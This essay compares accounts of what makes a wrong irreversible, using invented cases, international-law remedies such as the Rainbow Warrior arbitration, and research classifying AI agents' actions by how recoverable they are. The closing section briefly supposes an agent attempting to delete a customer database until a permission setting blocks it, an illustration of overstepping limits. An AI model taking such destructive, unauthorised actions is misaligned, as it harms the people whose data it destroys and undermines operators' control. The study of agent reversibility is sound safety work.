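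Researchers could separate some of these effects by comparing a fine that a centre chooses with an identical one that somebody else imposes. Parents would face the same charge but could infer the centre's attitude only from the fine it had chosen. Threatening people with sanctions can also make them less cooperative. In *When Punishment Fails*, Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment to find out how much of this effect came from the incentives and how much from the intentions behind the threat. They used one-shot investment games between two people, whereas parents at a day-care centre see the same staff every afternoon.

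### Strangers and lasting relationships

In a laboratory game, an experimenter can randomly assign people to receive a lie, an apology or a payment and measure how it affects their trust. These effects are hard to measure in real betrayals, because people who apologise to their friends differ in many ways from people who don't. Laboratory games are therefore good for testing whether something can affect trust, but less useful for predicting whether two friends will still be speaking in a year or how much trust they will have left.

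Even in the laboratory, passing money to a partner is an imprecise measure of trust. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports that changes in how much people could gain or lose affected their choices more than comparable changes in how likely the other person was to reciprocate. Someone may pass $6 to a person she distrusts because the possible return is worth the risk, but still refuse to lend that person a violin.

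Participants in a trust game also have no history with each other. A friend has behaved well for years, so one bad act should change your opinion of him less. If you thought there was a 1% chance that your neighbour was untrustworthy, learning that he had secretly pawned the violin would raise it to 20%, compared with 74% if you started from 10%. This assumes that your earlier opinion was based on good evidence. If you discover that he had been deceiving you for years, you have to reconsider many of the good acts as well.

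An act can also hurt more because you thought so well of the person. *Friend or foe*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes two studies in which researchers asked more than a thousand people about someone they had thought good who turned out to be bad. Most had known someone like this, such as an unfaithful partner or a friend or relative who had stolen from them. The more their opinion of the person had changed, the more they felt that the world no longer made sense. These studies concern real relationships, but people were looking back at them, and those who were still upset may have remembered thinking better of the person than they really had.

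The length of a relationship may also change which response works. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which admitting an offence restored cooperation better than denying it did after a short interaction, but worse after a longer one. They still expected their own results to hold in longer relationships. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that an apology might matter more in an established relationship than in a new one. Neither team tested people who already knew each other.

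The most important difference may be that people outside the laboratory can leave. Schweitzer's participants kept seeing their partner's honest decisions even when they refused to trust him, and the researchers acknowledge that this made trust easier to recover. If you stop speaking to your neighbour, you may never see the later behaviour that would have changed your mind. You would be more likely to see it if he were your boss or the father of your children.

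## Cases on which the accounts disagree

People who break with a friend after one bad act may be reacting to the act, the damage it did, or what it showed about the friend. In ordinary life these usually occur together, so nobody has to say which one they are reacting to. Five invented cases separate them.

- A club treasurer takes $2,000 from the safe on Friday night and puts it back on Saturday. Nobody needed the money in between, and nobody ever finds out.
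- A man poisons his business partner's coffee, but she knocks the cup over before she drinks any. A camera in the café recorded him, and she watches the film the next day.
- A conservator at an archive faints without warning and spills solvent over the only copy of a medieval song, which nobody has photographed.
- A road company fells a farmer's old oak while he is away. It didn't ask him, but it pays him $30,000, and he finds that with the money he is no worse off.
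- A woman tells a friend about an illness she wants to keep private, and the friend tells their colleagues.

| Case | The deed | Later choices | The harm | The uncompensated loss | The signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treasurer | Irreversible | None lost | Reversed | None remains | Nobody has received one |
| The poisoned coffee | Irreversible | None lost | No injury, though perhaps lasting fear | None, apart from any fear | Irreversible: she has seen the film |
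| The song | Irreversible, though nobody chose it | Irreversible: nobody can sing or study it | Irreversible | Perhaps made good for the archive, but not for others | Almost nothing to learn |
| The oak | Irreversible | Irreversible: he can no longer keep it | Irreversible | Made good | Irreversible: he knows what the company does without asking |
| The illness | Irreversible | Irreversible: she can't choose whether these people know | Irreversible: they can't unlearn it | Depends on what would leave her no worse off | Irreversible: she knows what her friend did |

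The columns for choices and harm agree in all five rows, but both are needed because the two accounts disagree in other cases. A landowner who permanently signs away the right to build on her meadow, and is glad she did, has closed off choices without harming anyone. Permanent ringing in the ears harms a man every day but may leave him free to do everything he did before. The two accounts usually agree because people use most of what they value, so losing it also leaves them with fewer choices.

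### Whether a deed matters once it leaves no trace

The treasurer's case involves something irreversible only on the deed account. The safe contains as much money as it did on Friday, but if the club asks its officers every January whether they have used its money for themselves, the treasurer cannot truthfully say no. If he played tennis on Friday, he couldn't truthfully deny that either, but the members have no right to be told about it.

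Taking the money gave the members a claim to an explanation, and putting it back did not remove that claim. International lawyers describe wrongs between states similarly. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, writes in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) that a wrongful act creates new legal relations between states in addition to those they already had. It quotes a 1938 court ruling that responsibility arises "immediately as between the two States".

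The treasurer still owes the members this explanation, just as the neighbour would owe you an apology even if he had forgotten the violin. An explanation is often a small thing to owe. If the treasurer had gambled the money away, he would owe the members $2,000 as well as the explanation, and most of them would ask about the money first.

### Whether one good can stand in for another

The treasurer may have put back different banknotes from the ones he took. Nobody minds, because one banknote is as good as another of the same value.

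The song is a harder case. Suppose a retired singer who learned it by heart years ago now writes it down. Choirs can sing it again, so for them the loss is reversed. A historian who wanted to date the ink or see what the scribe had crossed out has still lost that evidence. The choirs and the historian agree about what happened in the archive, but they disagree about whether the loss was reversed because the choirs cared about the song and the historian cared about the parchment.

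The archive's director may take a third view, that the archive is no worse off if the insurer pays for two other manuscripts she likes just as much. She can speak for the archive, but not for the choirs or the historian, who receive nothing from the insurer. There is also no way to ask the people not yet born who might have enjoyed the song.

### Whether the victim must accept the payment

The farmer never agreed to lose his oak, but under the compensation account, all that matters is whether the payment leaves him no worse off in his own judgment.

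Suppose, though, that he sends the cheque back. He is now worse off but could fix that by cashing it, so his loss is uncompensated but not incompensable. That description is accurate but doesn't explain why he returned the cheque. To find out, we could ask what he would have done if a storm had felled the tree and his insurer had sent him the same $30,000. If he would have cashed the insurer's cheque and felt no worse off, $30,000 makes up for losing the tree, and he is probably refusing the company's cheque because accepting it would make the felling look like a sale. If he would have felt the loss just as badly with the insurer's money, $30,000 isn't enough to make up for it.

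So a loss can be made good without the victim's agreement, but his refusal may show that he has a complaint about something besides the loss. The Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) distinguish several points at which a state might agree. If a state validly consents to an act beforehand, the act does not wrong it, as long as the other state stays within the limits of that consent. After a wrong, the injured state can usually choose compensation over restoration, or waive its claim entirely. It might waive the claim to preserve good relations and remain much worse off, while the farmer might refuse to waive anything even if he is no worse off.

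### Whether an unseen act signals anything

Other people could learn a good deal about the treasurer and the poisoner from what each of them did. The film would have been evidence even if the partner had never watched it, but she would then have inferred nothing from it. If the café had recorded over it that night, nobody could have inferred anything from it. People can therefore stop a signal before anyone receives it, but they can't make someone who has received it forget what they learned.

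The treasurer himself may have believed that he would never touch the club's money, and since Friday he has known otherwise. The definition of a signal leaves this out because it covers only what others infer. Yet people can be as surprised by their own conduct as by anyone else's, and the treasurer can't choose to unlearn what he did, just as the members couldn't if they found out. He also knows that he put the money back, which may reassure him more than it would reassure them.

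Expressive harm doesn't depend on anyone noticing, so this case can involve a wrong under a theory of expressive harm even though it involves no signal under the signal account.

When the woman's friend disclosed her illness, the colleagues learned about her health, but they learned nothing about her values from this. They also learned that the friend does not keep secrets. Both facts are equally hard to make them forget. The signal account covers only what they learned about the friend, although the woman wanted to keep them from learning about her health.

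### Counting lost trust as a harm

One account would be simpler than five, and the harm account looks like the best candidate, because trust is valuable and people are usually worse off without it. The woman whose friend revealed her secret has lost a confidante. If nobody can restore her trust, that loss is already an irreversible harm, and a separate signal account seems to add nothing.

This works less well for the poisoned coffee. The partner has also lost her trust in someone, but the man she trusted was prepared to kill her. If he had never made this attempt, she might have gone on trusting him until a later one succeeded. Learning the truth was horrible, but she is probably safer for knowing it. A defender of the harm account could count her distress as the irreversible harm, but even if she recovered from it completely, she would still know what he had done.

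Good acts are a clearer exception. A stranger jumps into a canal and pulls out a child. The child's father cannot unlearn how brave the stranger was, and his knowing it has harmed nobody.

A defender of the harm account could widen it from lasting harms to lasting effects, good or bad. An act can have lasting effects on what people can do, how well their lives go and what they know. The wider account combines the accounts based on choices, harm and signals, and also covers the colleagues' knowledge of the illness, which the signal account left out. But it is less useful for deciding what to do next. The people responsible might need to rebuild something, reopen an option or correct a false impression, and they can't work out which from knowing only that the act had a lasting effect.

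Two accounts remain outside it. Compensation offsets an effect without ending it, so the farmer's missing oak is a lasting effect even though he is no worse off. The deed is the cause of the effects, not one of them. We could include the deed by saying that the club's members have permanently become people whose treasurer once took their money. Every wrong, even the theft of a biscuit, would then have a permanent effect, and we would again face the objection that everything is irreversible.

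The account based on choices has the same difficulty. The treasurer has lost the option of being someone who never took the money. But he would also have lost an option if he had left it in the safe, because he could then never be someone who took it that Friday.

A defender of the compensation account might try to cover what the other accounts describe by putting a price on everything, including the wrong. Suppose each member, knowing the whole story, would be indifferent between having an honest treasurer and having this one plus $20. Then paying each member $20 would settle the treasurer's debt, including what was owed for the deed and the signal. Some members might agree. Others would say that a treasurer who takes the money and pays the $20 has misunderstood what was wrong with taking it. New Zealand made a similar objection in 1989, when it asked a tribunal for a remedy against France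 other than money.

### Three remedies between states

International law recognises three forms of reparation for a wrong, and a state may owe one or more of them. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrongful act, compensation pays for financial damage that restitution has not repaired, and satisfaction addresses any injury that the other two cannot repair. Satisfaction may consist of an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. It must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the state that gives it.

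The order matters because lawyers must say what remains after each step. *Reparation for Injury*, which contains the Commission's commentary on these rules, explains that restitution could aim at either the situation before the wrongful act or the one that would have existed without it. The Commission chose the first because officials can establish it without working out what would have happened otherwise. If a state seizes a ship and returns it after a year, it has made restitution. The year's lost earnings then come under compensation, which covers the difference between the two baselines.

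A state need not make restitution if doing so is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. The first exception covers permanently lost property but not domestic legal or political obstacles. The second sometimes allows a state to pay compensation for something it could have restored.

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 shows what payment can and cannot replace. Mines in Albanian waters had wrecked one British destroyer, damaged another, and killed and injured crew members. The International Court of Justice accepted a claim for £700,087 to replace the wrecked ship, and another for £50,048 to cover pensions, medical treatment and similar costs. The first sum could buy an equivalent destroyer, but the second only reimbursed the British government for what it had spent on the victims and their families, and did not measure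 the value of the sailors' lives.

Britain had also sent its navy to sweep those waters for mines after the explosions. Albania did not ask for money over the minesweeping. The Court declared that the operation had violated Albanian sovereignty, and said this declaration was "in itself appropriate satisfaction".

According to the Commission, compensation has no "expressive or exemplary character". It covers losses that can be assessed financially and does not condemn anyone. Satisfaction is for an affront to a state, which often arises from the breach itself, whatever its material consequences. The commentary's examples include insults to a flag and violations of an embassy's premises. In one, two Egyptian policemen tried and failed to enter the Italian consulate in Alexandria in 1888. On the harm account, their attempt left little or nothing to put right, much as in the case of the spilt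 coffee.

### The Rainbow Warrior

On 10 July 1985 two bombs sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland Harbour. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. The French prime minister admitted in September that French agents had sunk the ship under orders. Two of them, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, pleaded guilty in New Zealand to manslaughter and wilful damage and received ten-year prison sentences.

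The United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990) records that New Zealand wanted at least $9 million to settle the matter and France would pay no more than $4 million. In 1986 the two governments asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. He decided that France should pay $7 million and make a "formal and unqualified apology", and that New Zealand should hand over the two agents, who were to spend three years at a French military base on the Pacific island of Hao and could leave only if both governments agreed.

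The ship did not fly New Zealand's flag, and the man who died was not a New Zealander. New Zealand had costs of its own, such as the police investigation, but it also complained that France had violated its sovereignty by bombing the ship in its harbour. France could have replaced the ship and paid for the investigation without answering that complaint. Satisfaction exists because a state can still have a complaint when it has nothing left to recover and no costs left to claim.

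France then let both agents leave Hao before the three years were over, and New Zealand went to arbitration. It did not claim any financial loss this time. The arbitrators still found that the early release had caused public outrage and new damage. They described the damage as moral, political and legal, and said it resulted from the affront to New Zealand's dignity and to its highest authorities.

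New Zealand wanted the tribunal to order the agents, Mafart and Prieur, back to Hao. They were in Paris and physically able to return. The arbitrators refused because France's obligation to keep them on Hao had expired on 22 July 1989, while the case was under way, so the tribunal could no longer order their return.

New Zealand had not asked for money, even as a last resort. It argued that letting states pay for breaking a treaty would let them "buy the privilege" of doing so. The farmer who returns the company's cheque may think the same about his land. The arbitrators said they had the power to order a payment but chose not to, partly because neither side had argued about one. They declared that France had breached its obligations and held that this condemnation, made public, was appropriate satisfaction. They also recommended that the two countries set up a fund to promote friendly relations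 between their citizens, starting with $2 million from France.

A public declaration doesn't undo the deed or remove the agents from Paris. It also doesn't withdraw anything on France's behalf, because the arbitrators made it and France had denied any breach. But it marks the act as wrong with an authority that New Zealand could not have given its own complaint by repeating it. A friend who says "he shouldn't have done that to you" does something similar, with less authority.

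The case doesn't separate the remedies perfectly. The arbitrators concluded that the $7 million had covered moral as well as material damage, and that both governments had accepted this. The Commission's later rules exclude an affront to a state from compensation but still allow symbolic payments as satisfaction. So money can help to answer an insult, provided everyone understands that the payment is symbolic and not compensation.

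Lawyers experienced with restitution and compensation kept a third remedy, satisfaction, for what those two left unsettled. That is some evidence against treating every wrong as an unpaid loss, despite two reasons for doubt. A sceptic could object that states have no feelings and that satisfaction is only good manners between governments. States also have a practical reason to insist on satisfaction, because if a government accepts a fee for a bombing and says no more, other states may be willing to bomb it and pay the same fee. Some of the complaint that remains after payment may therefore be about future harm.

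In 2025 the International Court of Justice considered what states owe if they breach their obligations on climate change. *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the consequences include full reparation to injured states through restitution, compensation and satisfaction. Reparation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court didn't say which remedy any particular loss would call for, because that depends on the breach and the harm.

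The opinion also separates the deed from the harm. A state that commits a wrongful act is responsible for it whether or not the act does any damage, and if the act is continuing, the state must stop. Causation matters when another state asks for reparation. A low-lying country might therefore prove that a large emitter broke its obligations but fail to prove that the breach caused the loss of a particular beach.

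### Undo commands for software agents

Software developers have drawn similar distinctions for practical reasons. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by editing files, sending messages or making bookings, and their users need to know which mistakes they can undo.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four kinds. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. A reversible action $a$ has an exact inverse, $a^{-1}$:

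$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$$

An action $a$ is reversible if it has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, so that carrying out $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. For example, the agent can cancel a ticket and pay a fee. An action is irreversible if no further action can reverse or compensate for it, or if doing so would cost far too much, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

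Suppose a user changes her mind halfway through a task. The paper shows that if the agent has already done something compensable that conflicts with her new instructions, no plan can avoid having to compensate for it. If the agent has done something irreversible that conflicts with them, it cannot satisfy them completely. Both results follow from the definitions, so their usefulness depends on how well actions are sorted into these kinds. The experiments don't test that sorting, because the researchers labelled their simulated tools in advance.

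The first two classifications differ on sending an email. Zhai and colleagues classify it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* classifies deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. The first classification is based on whether the user can still reach an acceptable result, whereas what the recipient now knows matters in the second. If the email discloses the woman's illness, a correction will do very little for her.

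Zhai and colleagues also distinguish the state of the world from the agent's own memory, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point. In that limited sense, the agent can unlearn a secret, unlike the coworkers who read about it.

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to put that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper then sorts actions into five classes:

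| Class | What recovery would involve | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing: no outside state has changed | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step to an accepted equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
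| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Under the third condition, restoring a file perfectly doesn't count as exact restoration if an outsider has read the altered version. This brings something like the signal account into the definition of restoration, though the relevant knowledge is usually about the file's contents rather than anyone's values.

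The scheme classes actions by their intended effects, which is hard to defend in every case. If an agent changes a record and the system happens to notify an outsider, the paper classes the action by whether the agent can restore the record. But the outsider learns as much from an automatic notification as from a deliberate message with the same words. The researchers acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

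Under R2, the principal, meaning the one whose authority the agent is using, decides whether to accept compensation. That is reasonable when an agent books the wrong train for its own user. But if the road company had used an agent to order the felling, the company would be accepting an equivalent on the farmer's behalf.

The paper also tests what happens when somebody else has worked on a file since the agent changed it. In one scenario, an agent edits one paragraph and a colleague later changes another. In all four small files made for the test, restoring the saved copy recovered the original exactly but erased the colleague's work. A method that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, this method left the file as it was for a person to sort out.

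The saved copy restores the earlier state, while the comparison comes closer to the state that would have existed without the agent. But the comparison cannot always reach that state. If the agent had changed a sales figure from 40 to 400 and the colleague had then added a paragraph congratulating the sales team, the comparison would correct the figure but keep the congratulations. The researchers chose these cases to expose such problems, so the results show that such problems can occur but not how often.

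The same action can also fall into different classes in different circumstances. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved plain text, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so the description "close tab" is not enough to predict whether the text will survive. Relative reachability, the measure based on the states an agent can still reach, also depends on the agent's surroundings.

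Neither classification covers the failed poisoner. Likewise, if an agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission setting blocks it, there is nothing to restore. This omission is not a serious fault in a scheme for deciding when an agent should ask permission, but the company's engineers would still want to know why the agent tried to delete the database.

A registry accompanying the five classes gives each of 536 software tools a provisional label. One of the paper's two coauthors reviewed a sample of 150, rated 148 and agreed with the registry on 75, or 51%. An AI system had proposed most of these ratings, and the coauthor approved them in batches. As the paper says, the figure therefore doesn't measure agreement between independent reviewers. It also doesn't estimate the registry's accuracy.

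The mismatches indicate where the scheme is hard to apply. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, the coauthor kept one in that class and rated the other 30 more serious. The paper attributes the differences partly to different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.
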